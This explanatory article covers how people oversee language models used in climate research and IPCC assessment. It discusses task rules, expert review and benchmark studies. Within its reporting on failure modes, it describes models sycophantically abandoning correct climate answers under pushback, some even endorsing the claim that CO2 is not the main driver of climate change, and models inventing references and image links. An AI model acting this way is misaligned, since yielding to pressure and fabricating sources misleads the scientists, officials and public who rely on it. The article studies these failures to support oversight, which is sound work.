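# Human oversight of language models in climate science and environmental decisions: checking outputs, expert review and the spread of errors

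## What language models do in climate work, and what oversight means

A language model is an AI system that learns from large amounts of text and produces text in reply to a request. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. Climate scientists, environmental agencies and science communicators now use them to sift research papers, analyse data, draft reports and answer questions. Human oversight is everything people do to keep wrong outputs from leading to wrong findings or bad decisions: choosing which tasks to hand over, testing the model, checking its outputs and correcting the errors that got through. Oversight is hard because a model's false statements about the climate read as smoothly as its true ones, and because many of the field's important questions have no answer that a reader could look up.

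Climate scientists also use AI systems that predict weather rather than generate text, which are a separate subject from language models. In *Experts*, written for the specialist climate publication Carbon Brief, Tandon (2026) asked ten people in fields from climate forecasting to the electricity grid how they and their colleagues use AI. Those who spoke about forecasting meant these weather systems. Doug McNeall of the UK Met Office described models that learn from weather data to predict the next few hours, then use their own predictions as input to extend the forecast up to two weeks. The European forecasting centre now issues forecasts from such a system alongside those from its traditional one. McNeall also remarked that short forecasts are easy to evaluate because the observations soon arrive, while a projection of a future climate lies outside anything on record. Some language model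 outputs are likewise easier to check than others, and Tandon lists over-reliance on unverified results among the risks of AI in the field generally.

### The main uses

*Seven Ways to Use LLMs in the Earth and Space Sciences* (Camporeale and Bortnik, 2026), published in the American Geophysical Union's magazine Eos, argues that language models can take part in every stage of research because language connects all the stages. Published studies cover a narrower range of uses. *Applications of Generative Large Language Models in Environmental Science* (Raeissi and Knapen, 2025) reviews 51 peer-reviewed articles found by February 2025. About 60% dealt with climate, and the most common use by far was extracting information from papers, policy documents and datasets. The models in those articles are now old, but models are still used in these ways.

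Literature screening means sorting a long list of papers into relevant and irrelevant ones. It is one step of evidence synthesis, in which a team finds, selects, appraises and combines studies by a method stated in advance. Recall, the share of all relevant studies that the search or screen keeps, matters most at this step because nobody will notice a missing paper in later steps. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (McGuire, 2026) tested six AI tools against a published review of the Spanish plume, a flow of hot air from Iberia that can set off thunderstorms further north. The review's 102 articles served as the answer key. In the initial searches, the best tool found 42 of them, a recall of 41%. With access to a library's subscriptions, OpenAI's Codex went from 42 articles to 82, and Anthropic's Claude Code from 15 to 79.

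McGuire then gave three of the tools all 102 papers and had them pick out those that discuss the plume at length. The tools found all 18, but they also selected 40% to 79% of the other 84, which mention the plume only in passing. A scientist who relied on these selections would have read 34 to 66 papers unnecessarily, which is less serious than missing the papers that never turned up in the search.

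In data analysis, the model often writes computer code and may run it too. Columbia Climate School's *Event Recap* (2026), on a meeting held that September, describes "agentic" systems that plan, write and run code, then iterate on their own results with limited human oversight. If a scientist wanted the warming trend at a group of weather stations, an agent could write a script, run it, fix any errors and return an estimate and a chart. The scientist might never look at the steps in between. Language models can also be part of a larger system. Balcacer and colleagues, whose work is included in Raeissi and Knapen's review, combined them with environmental sensors to predict pollution in marine ecosystems.

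One use of language models is drafting. *AI-Assisted Scientific Assessment* (Buck, Caesar and colleagues, 2026) describes a Gemini-based assistant that wrote the first version of a report on the Atlantic's overturning circulation, which 13 climate scientists then corrected and expanded.

Language models usually answer climate questions through a chatbot. Labonnote and colleagues, also in the 2025 review, built one to make climate topics more accessible, and Giudici and colleagues built another to guide people through sustainability at home. Many people ask a general chatbot instead of a purpose-built one.

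That last habit makes language models a channel of public communication, whether or not scientists intended it. In an online experiment, Wang (2026), in *Countering climate misinformation with large language models*, had US adults use ChatGPT to evaluate claims about the climate, then rate the credibility of the claims and the replies. The ratings depended mostly on differences between participants. Those who accepted the scientific consensus, followed climate change, already knew ChatGPT or were younger gave higher ratings. How credible an answer seems therefore depends heavily on the reader, so that impression would be a poor substitute for checking the answer.

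### How an IPCC report comes about

Climate science had an elaborate procedure for checking text long before language models existed. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), founded in 1988, is the UN body that assesses climate research. Its 195 member governments take all major decisions, and it works in cycles of about seven years. The last cycle produced the sixth assessment report (AR6), and work on the seventh (AR7) has begun. A background paper for the IPCC's *Workshops on Engaging Diverse Knowledge Systems and Methods of Assessment* (2026) describes the procedure. Members of a steering committee wrote the paper, and the IPCC has not endorsed it.

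Governments and observer organisations nominate five or six people for every author position, and the elected leaders of each working group choose among them. A chapter has 10 to 20 authors. Coordinating lead authors are responsible for the whole chapter, lead authors write its sections, and contributing authors supply technical material. AR7 has 664 authors, including review editors.

IPCC authors first write a rough draft for internal reading. Outside experts, who volunteer and pass a screening, comment on the next version, the "first-order draft". The second-order draft goes to both experts and governments, along with a first version of the Summary for Policymakers. Authors must respond to every comment and give a reason for any they reject, and two or three review editors per chapter make sure that they have considered the comments. In AR6, the working group on cutting emissions received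 about 22,000 comments in the expert round and 32,000 in the combined round. Governments then comment on the final summary and meet to approve it line by line, after which the authors may adjust the underlying chapters slightly to match. Once governments have accepted the report, the IPCC publishes all the comments and responses. The process can take three to four years.

For oversight, expert review means that people who know the field judge a text or analysis and can require changes. An IPCC reviewer cannot dictate a sentence, but the reviewer's comments have some force because authors must answer them publicly.

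IPCC authors also have to state how sure they are, using a fixed vocabulary called calibrated language. Confidence terms such as "high confidence" express both how good the evidence is (its type, amount, quality and consistency) and how far the literature agrees. Probability terms stand for ranges, so "likely" means a chance of at least 66% and "virtually certain" means at least 99%. People use these words more loosely in everyday writing. A model that changes "likely" to "will" while shortening a paragraph has changed the finding, and a reader who does not know the definitions will not notice.

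Language models appeal to a body like the IPCC because it has so much to read. According to the IPCC paper, the climate literature doubles roughly every five to six years, which means it grows to between 2.2 and 2.6 times its size within a single seven-year cycle. AR6 cited some 60,000 references, and the number of new studies published each year now about equals the number the panel assessed in its first four cycles combined. The steering committee members conclude that author teams cannot get through this much literature by hand, but they are also wary of using language models to do it. In its guidance for the report on cities, the IPCC tells authors not to write assessment text with AI.

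### What goes wrong

A hallucination is a false statement, reference or figure that a model presents as true, such as a citation to a nonexistent paper on Greenland's ice sheet. Image generators also hallucinate. Early in 2026, an office of the US National Weather Service posted a forecast map showing two nonexistent Idaho towns, "Whata Bod" and "Orangeotild", according to Ars Technica's *The weather and climate science AI revolution isn't revolutionary* (2026). The names came from an AI-generated image made for social media, not from the forecast model.

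A common remedy is retrieval-augmented generation, in which the model first receives passages found in a chosen collection of documents and then answers from them. For example, when someone asks about sea-level rise, the software searches AR6 for relevant paragraphs and the model uses them to write its reply. The aim is better grounding, the degree to which each claim in an output is supported by a source that exists and contains it. Retrieval makes grounding easier to check, because a reader can compare the output with the retrieved passages, but it does not guarantee that every claim is grounded. The three tools in McGuire's test had access to every paper when they wrote their syntheses. Two experts who graded the syntheses blind found them largely accurate, but sometimes found unsupported claims, misquotations and overstated consensus.

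Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with the user instead of holding to the evidence. UNESCO and University College London tested for it in a report they presented at the COP31 climate conference in November 2026. The researchers challenged correct answers from 15 models, at first with plain disagreement and later with claims of expertise and made-up evidence. Global Issues' *AI gets climate science right* (2026) reports that every model changed at least one correct answer, and that some ended up endorsing the claim that carbon dioxide is not the main driver of climate change. Among the answers that changed, about eight in ten did so at the first sign of disagreement. Asking a model "are you sure?" is therefore not a check on its answer, since a changed answer may reflect the question more than the facts.

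Over-reliance is the human error of accepting a model's output when it is wrong. Researchers use the term "automation bias" for people's tendency to defer to a machine by default. A town planner over-relies on a chatbot, for example, by copying its figure for local sea-level rise into a flood plan without noticing that the figure is for a different emissions scenario.

### Tasks with a quick check and tasks without one

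The harm these faults do depends on how quickly someone can detect them. Buck and colleagues distinguish verification-rich tasks, where people can quickly test answers against a fact or an experiment, from verification-poor ones, where answers rest on experts weighing conflicting evidence. Verification here means comparing an output with something independent of the model, such as a source, a measurement or a repeated calculation.

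Observatories measure the concentration of CO2 in the air and publish the record. If a language model gets last year's average wrong, anyone who opens the record will see the error within a minute.

A tipping point is a threshold beyond which a change in part of the climate system drives itself on and becomes hard to reverse. Nobody can determine the risk of passing one by experiment or look it up in a table. For the Atlantic circulation, direct observations, traces of past climates and computer models give conflicting evidence, so the state of knowledge depends on how specialists weigh each kind after debating it. A language model's paragraph on the subject may mislead even if every sentence is true, because it relies on the weaker studies or omits the caveat a specialist would have put first.

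Buck and colleagues write that hallucinations do little harm in verification-rich work because comparison with reality corrects them immediately. That is true only if somebody makes the comparison. Most fields, they note, contain both questions that are easy to verify and questions that are not. Even a paragraph on tipping points can contain both. A patient assistant could check whether the cited paper exists and whether it reports the figure in question, but weighing the evidence needs expert review.

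The UNESCO and UCL results suggest that models may also be weaker on questions whose answers are hard to verify. The best models scored between 88% and 96% on textbook-style climate questions. When the researchers asked whether two climate policies together would achieve more than, less than or the same as their separate effects, the models averaged 33.8%, no better than guessing among the three options. The comparison is rough because the first figure covers only the best models and the second is an average. The policy questions are also an imperfect example of hard-to-verify questions, because the researchers had an answer key for them.

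### Three points of oversight

People can intervene before anyone uses the model, at each output, and after the result has gone out.

Oversight before use means deciding which tasks to give the model and testing it on cases where the right answer is known. Experts can grade the answers, or a second language model can, known as a model judge. A model judge is fast, but it may miss the same errors as the model it grades. Some teams don't test the language model at all. According to the review by Raeissi and Knapen, Ochieng and colleagues evaluated their prediction system as a whole but never the language model that turned its predictions into recommendations. Even a careful test goes out of date, because companies update their models and the same question can get a different answer months later.

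When most people speak of a human-in-the-loop, they mean a workflow in which a person must approve, correct or complete each model output before anyone uses it. Such a workflow can require approval without ensuring that anyone verifies the output, mainly because there are too many outputs to check. The IPCC paper mentions screening jobs of more than 50,000 records. At two minutes each, checking every decision would take one person around 1,670 hours, close to a working year, and would use up most of the time the model was supposed to save. Teams therefore check a sample, or only the doubtful cases, and the paper asks how to keep the rest from being "accepted by default due to volume or time pressure".

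After release, oversight means finding errors, correcting them and telling the people who relied on them. The weather office's Idaho map was already public when its invented towns made the news. Any reader can see that a town called "Whata Bod" is a mistake, but a wrong confidence level in a summary of AR6 is harder to spot, and it may have been copied into other documents by the time a specialist notices it.

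## Deciding which tasks a model may do

Someone has to decide what work to give a model before anyone tests it or checks its output. People usually sort tasks into three groups: those they may hand over freely, those they may hand over if they check the result, and those they must do themselves. Someone also has to answer for the model's mistakes, and it is better to decide who before they happen.

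The IPCC has decided which tasks a model may do for one report, the Special Report on Climate Change and Cities, the first product of the AR7 cycle. Its authors work under an October 2025 guidance note on AI from the co-chairs of the three working groups and their technical support units, the small staffs that help the co-chairs run each assessment.

### The rules for the Cities report

The IPCC's workshop paper *Background material* (2026) sets out the note's rules on AI use. Authors are fully responsible for the text they deliver, whatever tools they used. They may use AI for tasks such as searching, translating and organising datasets, as long as they document its use and verify the result. They may not use it to write assessment text, draw scientific conclusions, create summaries or develop figures.

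The co-chairs' teams revised the note after authors commented on it. It now has a seven-page table of uses, each colour-coded as permitted, use with caution or prohibited. The uses include literature discovery, translation, data analysis, code, brainstorming, text refinement and quality control.

It probably has to be that long, because the short version of the rule leaves many cases open. For instance, code and figures have separate headings, yet most scientific figures are made with code. An author who has a model write a plotting script has had help with a figure, but whether the model "developed" the figure depends on who chose the data, the axes and the colour scale. Text refinement is also hard to classify. Correcting a paragraph's grammar is very different from writing the paragraph, but even light editing can change how certain a finding sounds.

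Each author team must document its AI use and report it, chapter by chapter, on an AI Usage Declaration form. The support units also check all submitted material for AI use and plagiarism. A detector can at best find sentences that a model wrote. It cannot detect that an author asked a chatbot which of two studies was more credible, accepted the answer and then wrote the sentence herself. The note prohibits that use too, but only the declaration could reveal it, and that depends on what authors remember and are willing to admit. The declaration therefore does little about careless teams, though it gives conscientious ones a reason to keep records.

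The form also covers only the chapter itself. AI is already part of the science that the IPCC assesses, from the processing of satellite images to the research papers themselves. A chapter prepared without a model may still rely on a review for which a model screened the literature, and the chapter's authors would know this only if it was disclosed in the review.

Making authors fully responsible works when they can check what they sign, which is harder with translation. A lead author who uses a model to read a Portuguese study of flooding in Recife probably can't read Portuguese, so she can't tell whether the translation has dropped a "not". She is as responsible for what she writes about that study as for the rest of her text, but she knows much less about whether it is correct. Uses like this also need a rule about who checks the output, which for translation would have to be a colleague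 who reads the language.

### How other bodies draw the line

The IPCC paper summarises guidance that the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) drafted in 2023 for its seventh Global Environment Outlook (GEO-7), a worldwide assessment. UNEP required the contributing experts to draft all text, research and graphics themselves, and it excluded generated text from manuscripts, much as the Cities note does. Its guidance was stricter than the note about permission, requiring experts to get UNEP's approval before any use of generative AI. Each publication also had to disclose the use to the public.

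Prior approval lets someone outside the author team stop a badly chosen tool before it does harm. It would be hard to run in a body with hundreds of authors, many of whom might want to use an AI search tool every day, and people who expect a slow answer tend not to ask. Public disclosure seems easier for other bodies to adopt. People who will rely on the report can see a disclosure printed in it, but only staff see a form sent to a support unit.

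UNEP's draft also lists benefits of AI tools, including help for experts who are not native English speakers and a wider search of the literature. One of its precautions is to limit video and audio recordings of the experts, because someone could use the recordings to make avatars that impersonate them.

Evidence synthesis has its own guidance, *Responsible Use of AI in Evidence Synthesis* (RAISE), which James Thomas and colleagues published in 2025. The IPCC paper cites RAISE as part of the field's effort to write comprehensive guidelines, and also cites a Wellcome Trust report from December 2024 on the lack of rigorous evaluations of AI tools for this work. A team that marks screening as "permitted" because a vendor describes its product as accurate therefore has very little evidence for that decision.

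Rules are easier to write for evidence synthesis than for an IPCC chapter, because a synthesis already consists of named steps. A team can allow a model to select studies but not to appraise them, and readers of the protocol can see where the model was involved. Traditional literature reviews, which remain the dominant way of bringing together empirical evidence on climate, typically lack such a protocol, so readers could not tell from a statement like "We used AI to help assess the literature" which tasks the model did.

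The UN also has principles for the ethical use of AI across its system, which the Cities note requires authors to follow. They cover matters such as avoiding harm, fairness, privacy and sustainability, but don't specify which tasks a model may do. The most relevant principle for that decision is proportionality, under which the use of AI should be justified and go no further than necessary. According to the IPCC paper, agentic systems can use five to ten times more resources per task than simpler methods, and resource use can vary by a factor of 100 between approaches to similar tasks.

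A small, specialised model would often be more proportionate to the task than a large general one. For example, a support unit that wants to sort review comments by topic could train a classifier for that job. The classifier would take little computing power to run thousands of times, and the unit could freeze it so that the same comment always gets the same label. But someone must first label thousands of examples by hand. A general language model needs no such preparation, which helps explain why people use one even when it is wasteful.

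### What the Panel has done so far

The co-chairs and their staff produced the Cities note. The Panel's member governments have moved more slowly. In early 2025 they considered a proposal for two workshops, one on diverse knowledge systems and one on methods of assessment, including AI. Under the proposal, recommendations were due before AR7's lead authors first met (IPCC, 2025). The lead authors met in December 2025, but the workshops took place in Reading, in the UK, from 10 to 12 February 2026, so the AR7 teams started work without the recommendations.

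The background paper listed starting questions for participants in the Workshop on Methods of Assessment. These included which tasks are mainly repetitive pattern recognition and which need synthesis and judgement, what to do with tasks that fall in between, and how much verification authors have time for. Another was whether AI assistance might shift judgement from experts in the field to "those most comfortable with AI tools". This could happen unintentionally if, for example, one of a chapter's fifteen authors is quick with an AI agent and that author's searches determine what the other fourteen read.

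The University of Reading's *IPCC Workshops Impact Report* confirms that both workshops produced recommendations. These address the Panel, its authors and support units, researchers and funders. In June the IPCC (2026) published the report of the companion workshop, which dealt with Indigenous, local and practitioner knowledge. A disclaimer at the front of that report rules out any implied endorsement by the Panel, so workshop recommendations are only advice. They can still have practical effects, since the co-chairs of the Cities report planned to build the methods workshop's recommendations into their work as far as possible.

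Governments discussed AI in Bangkok in March 2026, as part of a review of the IPCC's procedures that is supposed to take place every five years. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *64th Session of the IPCC (IPCC-64)* (2026) describes the debate. The IPCC's elected scientific leadership had put AI on a list of twelve topics. Kenya, Belgium, India and Brazil called for guidelines on it. Russia said authors should not use AI as an authoritative source of information, while Iraq favoured introducing it because it could save a lot of time.

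The IPCC's legal officer suggested that changes in practice or new guidance could deal with every topic on the list, so the Panel could act on AI without amending its procedures. Governments still couldn't agree whether to set up a task group or when the review should end. They decided to return to the matter at future sessions "as appropriate", without setting a date.

The support units have not waited for governments to agree on rules. Working Group II already has an AI officer, and a progress report from Working Group I referred to hiring one. Kenya asked whether every unit would have such a post. An officer who answers the same day may be more useful to an author unsure whether a task is allowed than a rule that governments negotiate for years, although three officers could easily give different answers.

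According to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026), the next session, in Addis Ababa in October, broke down over when to publish the AR7 reports, which governments had by then failed to settle at six meetings in a row. The IPCC set aside three days in December for the two unresolved items, the work plan and the budget (Bomzan, *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December*, Third World Network, 2026). Governments then agreed a budget for 2027 but deferred the timeline again (Carbon Brief, *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks*, 2026).

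### The list of what AI cannot do

The background paper for the workshops also lists, in a table, seven things that AI cannot do. It claims that better versions of today's systems will not remove these limits, which "reflect the inherent architecture of how these systems operate". A task list could rely on the seven items for decades if this were right, but some of them concern what a model is able to do, others concern who is entitled to make a judgement, and several mix the two.

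| AI cannot, according to the IPCC paper | What the limit concerns |
|---|---|
| Replace expert judgement on scientific quality | Mostly ability |
| Assess causation or resolve genuine scientific disagreement | Both |
| Understand context beyond its training data | Ability |
| Assign confidence or likelihood ratings | Both |
| Navigate normative or value-laden questions | Mostly accountability |
| Ensure its own transparency or auditability | Both |
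| Function independently without human direction | Both |

The item on training data is the weakest. The background paper gives the example of a model trained on literature from before 2020, which could not meaningfully assess a climate phenomenon first observed in 2024 or 2025. That is true if the model answers from memory, but most of the objection disappears if it is given the 2025 papers, as happens in the retrieval systems the same paper describes. Its claim that models cannot reason about genuinely novel situations is too sweeping for the models of late 2026. The item's better point is that models trained mainly on research from the Global North may miss the significance of impacts elsewhere. That is a fault in the data, and the IPCC's sources already have a similar one, since the overwhelming majority of its references are in English.

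The paper argues that a model might find a highly cited study but that only an expert can judge whether the citations reflect scientific merit or controversy. A model that reads the citing papers could at least report how many of them dispute the study, and people can test whether it does so reliably. The evidence so far is mixed. Experts found the AI syntheses in McGuire's study largely accurate, but the models that UNESCO and UCL tested did no better than guessing on how climate policies interact. Both results come from particular models at a particular time, and neither is much evidence about model architecture.

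The entry on scientific disagreement is more careful. It says that a model can report which of two positions has more support in the published literature, but cannot judge which set of physical assumptions is more defensible. This claim about ability is hard to establish, because specialists themselves disagree about such assumptions and there is no agreed answer to check a model's judgement against. Even if a model argued the point well, the authors would still have to decide whether they were persuaded.

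The paper cites research showing that general-purpose models tend to be overconfident and that specialised ones struggle with the reasoning behind the IPCC's confidence levels. Their performance may improve, but a model's prediction would still not be the judgement that a confidence rating reports. "High confidence" in an IPCC report means that a team of authors has reached that judgement, sometimes with the help of knowledge not yet published. A model might predict the team's rating nine times out of ten, but correctly predicting a jury's verdict isn't the same as delivering one. If the authors simply copied the prediction, "high confidence" would no longer mean what readers take it to mean.

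The claim that a model's limits come from its architecture is most convincing for transparency, because nobody can fully explain why a neural network marks one paper as relevant and another as irrelevant. Critics also complain that providers update their models and keep their training data secret, and that models give varying answers to the same question, but these are largely matters of choice. A team that needs to reproduce a 2026 result in 2029 can run a model itself and keep that version.

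Human experts, like language models, can't fully explain their judgements. The IPCC compensates for this by requiring experts to respond to every comment and publishing their responses. A model could also write a response, perhaps a good one, but nobody could hold the model to it at the next meeting.

An IPCC meeting in Bangkok gave a small example of a value-laden question. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, governments could not approve the reports of their three previous sessions. Germany and France wanted the text to name the countries that spoke, while Saudi Arabia opposed counting how many had taken each side. A language model could have written fluent minutes in either style within seconds, but it would not have helped resolve the disagreement, which was about whose objections the reports should show and how much weight those objections should appear to have.

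Agents already plan, run and revise analyses, so the entry on working without direction is partly out of date as a description of what models can do. It still holds for what they have the authority to do, and the same limit applies to people. Governments agree the outline of every IPCC report, and a chapter team cannot simply swap its assigned question for a more interesting one.

An organisation that records why it bars models from each task will know which restrictions to revisit. If models are barred from a task because they do it badly, the restriction needs a review date, since the next model may do it well. The restriction should stay, however well models score, when a particular person must make the judgement.

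### Legitimacy and rival assessments

One objection to keeping the second kind of bar is that, if a model eventually assesses evidence better than the authors do, insisting on human judgement would make the report less accurate. People would then plan sea walls and harvests using worse information.

*Four scenarios for an IPCC navigating Artificial Intelligence* (Holly Jean Buck, Al Khourdajie and colleagues, 2025) identifies three areas in which the IPCC must choose how to use AI: finding literature, assessing it and communicating what the report contains. Oliver Geden, a co-author, is also a vice-chair of an IPCC working group. The paper treats these choices as social and political as well as technical, because IPCC reports must be both scientifically sound and accepted by 195 governments. A government that has approved a summary line by line cannot easily disown it afterwards. AI could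 improve the science and still weaken that commitment if governments felt that a machine from one company in one country had weighed the evidence.

A later version of the work, *Potential futures for the IPCC's approach to artificial intelligence* (2026), sets out four possible futures: AI agents spread rapidly, people come to see AI as more reliable than experts, researchers stay cautious, or the public turns against AI. A strict ban would look slow and inflexible in the first two cases and sensible in the other two. Nobody knows which will happen, and more than one could happen at once in different countries, which is a good reason to write rules that are easy to revise.

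If people come to trust AI more than experts, rival assessments could emerge. The IPCC's trouble with its timetable makes this more plausible. Governments will complete the second global stocktake, the Paris Agreement's formal check on collective progress, in late 2028. Carbon Brief reported that the IPCC's chair, Jim Skea, had warned that the reports could be ready for it only if governments agreed a timeline by the end of 2026. According to Bomzan, under one of the four options being considered in October, the reports on impacts and on cutting emissions would not appear until April and July 2029.

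A ministry that wants an up-to-date assessment for the stocktake could have an AI agent write one from the recent literature in a day. The assessment might be accurate, but it would have no authors chosen from every region and no published answers to critics. A government that disliked its conclusions could commission another from a different model, or from the same model with different instructions. Negotiators would then have to settle which assessment to use before they could discuss the climate.

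The legitimacy argument has limits, however. The IPCC's procedure does not prevent political fights over its science. In Bangkok, Saudi Arabia, with India's support, asked for the deletion of an annex reporting on a workshop about tipping points, which human experts had held in the ordinary way. Much of the work behind a report also has no bearing on whether governments accept it. A delegation is unlikely to reject a chapter because software sorted the reviewers' comments. The argument is strong for assessing evidence and wording conclusions. It is weaker for finding literature, where the main worry is whether the search missed something, and it gives no reason to do clerical work by hand.

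### Six tasks sorted

The sorting below depends on how soon somebody would notice a wrong output and whether the output is worth anything without a particular person's judgement behind it. It is not taken from the Cities note, and an organisation with different stakes could reasonably sort some of the tasks differently.

People can freely let a model send review comments to the right chapter. If it sends a comment about sea walls to the food chapter, that chapter's authors will notice and pass it on. The main danger is that a comment reaches nobody, and the support unit can guard against that by comparing the number of comments that go in with the number that come out.

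A model may **translate studies from other languages**. A rough translation is good enough for deciding whether a paper is worth reading, and without one the author might never have considered the paper. If the chapter then cites the paper for a finding or a number, someone who reads the language should compare the translated passage with the original.

When a model screens 50,000 records, its decisions also need checks, mainly on the papers it rejected, since nobody will come across those later. Reviewers can check a sample of these and test whether the model keeps papers the team already knows are relevant.

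A model may write code to calculate a warming trend if someone tests the code and reads it. A scientist can test it by running it on invented data with a known trend and checking that it returns that trend. This test may not reveal how the code handles gaps in real station records, where a poor choice produces a believable but wrong trend, so someone should read at least that part line by line.

The chapter's authors should rate confidence in a finding about the Atlantic circulation themselves, because the answer can't be checked quickly and the rating is supposed to be their judgement. Afterwards, a model could usefully search the chapter for places where "likely" appears next to a probability of 50%, and the authors could decide what to do about each one.

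**Choosing the sea-level scenario for a town's flood plan** should stay with people as well, even if a model can answer questions about the projections better than anyone at the town hall. The model can collect the figures and explain how the scenarios differ. But councillors should decide whether residents pay more to plan for the unlikely high estimate or accept more risk by planning for the middle one, because the councillors have to defend that choice to them.

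## Testing a model before it is used

After a team decides which tasks a model may do, it still has to find out whether a particular model does them well enough. Researchers have worked on this since 2023. The models they tested are out of date, but their methods are still useful for designing tests.

### Grading the writing and the content separately

In *Assessing Large Language Models on Climate Information* (2024), Bulian, Schäfer and colleagues tested seven models, including GPT-4 and ChatGPT-3.5, in September and October 2023. They took 100 questions from popular Google searches in the US and 100 from the climate myths listed on the website Skeptical Science, and had GPT-4 generate 100 more from Wikipedia articles. Each model answered in three or four sentences. Three raters who had a relevant education and had passed an admission test graded each answer.

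The raters scored four dimensions of presentation (style, clarity, correct language and tone) and four of content (accuracy, specificity, completeness and the treatment of uncertainty). These eight dimensions break down into 30 issues, such as a self-contradiction or a finding quoted out of context.

Almost all the models wrote clear, fluent text, but all of them scored lower on content. ChatGPT had the best scores for style, clarity and language but ranked between fourth and last on the four content dimensions, and GPT-4 scored higher on all four. A science editor who compared the two by reading a few answers might well have chosen ChatGPT despite its weaker content.

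One question was whether we are heading towards an ice age. A typical answer correctly said no, then discussed heatwaves, sea level and rainfall. Nothing in it was false, but an expert would more likely have used the space for temperature records from land, air and ocean. A grader who marks answers only as true or false would miss this difference.

In a follow-up, the researchers described the grading criteria to GPT-4 in its instructions. Its completeness score rose from 2.72 to 2.97 and its accuracy from 3.77 to 3.92, while clarity fell from 4.34 to 4.24. These changes are small, but they are a reason to test a model with the instructions people will use at work.

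The team also checked whether Wikipedia supported the key points of GPT-4's answers. The results had almost no correlation with the raters' scores for content (0.03 for accuracy). One reason is that checking sources doesn't show what an answer leaves out, so a test has to grade completeness as well as whether sources support the answer.

Raters normally had help from GPT-4, which criticised each answer on every dimension and quoted Wikipedia to support its criticisms of the content. They reported more issues with this help than without it. Raters who had received it in earlier studies but now worked alone reported a number in between, apparently because they had learned what to look for.

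Raters who report more issues aren't necessarily finding more real errors, so the researchers wrote 30 examples that each had a known issue. A majority of the three raters caught the issue in 23 examples (77%) with GPT-4's help and in 18 (60%) without it. That is encouraging, but the sample is small. Because every example had a fault, the exercise also couldn't measure how often GPT-4's help led raters to report faults that weren't there, a risk that Bulian and colleagues acknowledge.

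### CLINB: real questions and three groups of people

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for comparing models. *CLINB* (Huebscher, Mach and colleagues, 2025) presents one for climate questions, built at Google DeepMind with several universities. The questions came from the logs of ChatClimate, a chatbot that answers users' questions from AR6. Scientists chose about 30 on each of six topics, from weather extremes to climate finance. They judged that authoritative sources could settle 36% of the questions, that 35% needed technical sophistication and that 29% were still under debate.

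Six senior academics oversaw the work. Five were climate scientists with leading roles in IPCC or US national assessments, and the sixth specialised in climate finance. The team also recruited 40 "experts", mostly PhD students and postdocs, and 17 "advocates" from the community around Climate Fresk, which runs public workshops on the IPCC's findings. Nine of the advocates had doctorates, so they were not typical laypeople.

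For each question, at least three people each produced a "hybrid" answer. Gemini 2.5 Flash drafted an outline and then a text, and the person corrected both, searched for evidence, and added or removed references and images. The team added one answer written by the model alone and another that merged the rest, which made 1,330 candidate answers in total. Experts and advocates then compared answers in pairs, never judging their own, and recorded 8,654 preferences with reasons.

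Gemini 2.5 Pro used the answers and preferences to draft a rubric for each question, listing what a good answer must contain and which mistakes to expect. The senior scientists corrected the drafts. They were impressed, but some drafts lacked nuance or did not cover whether the question itself made sense. For example, the rubric for one question on limiting warming needed to mention overshoot scenarios, in which temperatures pass the target and later come back down.

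Counting votes alone would not have worked. One user asked about the CESM1 Large Ensemble, a set of climate simulations. According to Gemini's notes on its draft rubric, the answer with the most votes named the wrong version of CESM1's atmospheric component.

Once the rubrics were ready, the team had six models answer the questions alone. A model judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro again, compared their answers with each other and with the highest-ranked hybrid answer to each question. Experts regraded 1,976 of these comparisons among the top five competitors, and the senior scientists regraded 72 where the experts and the judge had disagreed.

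The table gives the results as Elo ratings, which convert wins and losses into points, as in chess. On the usual scale, a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of contests and a lead of 200 about 76%. Only the gaps within a column matter, because each group graded a different set of contests.

| Answers from | Model judge | Experts | Senior scientists |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1150 ± 19 | 906 ± 18 | 1040 ± 115 |
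| Claude Opus 4.1 | 1135 ± 19 | 1115 ± 20 | 1149 ± 111 |
| OpenAI o3 | 1018 ± 18 | 950 ± 20 | 959 ± 114 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 969 ± 18 | 1015 ± 18 | 943 ± 144 |
| Hybrid | 945 ± 18 | 1015 ± 20 | 910 ± 115 |

Huebscher and colleagues conclude that the best models match or exceed people with PhD-level training in knowledge and presentation, which is impressive for late 2025. However, the people in the comparison were editing a weaker model's drafts, and nobody in the study wrote answers unaided.

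The evidence behind the answers was much worse. The models invented between 10% and 25% of their references, with o3 at the top of that range. When the instructions required an image, they also invented 50% to 80% of the image links. The team had switched search off but required a web address for every piece of evidence, so the models had to produce addresses from memory, which few people could do either. The figures therefore can't be applied to models that search the web, for which CLINB has no figures. Even when a link works, the page may not support the claim.

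### Why the hybrid answers lost

GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 beat the hybrid answers by about 200 points in the judge's ratings. Huebscher and colleagues attribute the gap to the assisting model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, rather than to human involvement. Gemini came last, at 868 points, and an editor who starts from a thin draft can correct it without adding the depth that a stronger model would have supplied.

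The hybrids beat Flash alone by 77 points. That gain can't be credited entirely to editing, because the curators could also search the web and the contest used only the best hybrid for each question. The team didn't test whether experts improve the answers of a strong model, which would have required giving them GPT-5 and comparing the results with GPT-5 alone.

The contest also rewarded the best short answer overall, whereas oversight is mainly meant to keep harmful errors out. An editor who deletes an invented reference has done something useful even if the answer remains superficial. Hybrid answers often won because all their links worked. But they averaged 4.8 references, against 9.2 in the assisting model's own answers, and the judge had instructions to reward the answer with more valid references, so a hybrid could lose points because its editor had carefully cut references.

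Effort also made a difference. The advocates annotated more, searched more and added more evidence than the experts did, and the experts rated the advocates' answers above their own group's. But the advocates were worse at telling strong answers from weak ones, so people who are good at improving answers may not be the best people to grade them.

### Why experts and senior scientists disagreed

The experts ranked GPT-5 last of the five, while the senior scientists ranked it second. Huebscher and colleagues suspect that familiarity played a part, because the experts had already read many Gemini and hybrid answers, and GPT-5's answers were terser and used more mathematical notation. The experts also marked GPT-5 down for supplying no images, which mattered less to the senior scientists.

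When the experts scored knowledge alone, they too ranked the hybrid answers last. They were less confident in these scores than in their scores for references and images, probably because checking every technical detail takes too long. People who are short of time judge what they can see quickly, such as a good chart.

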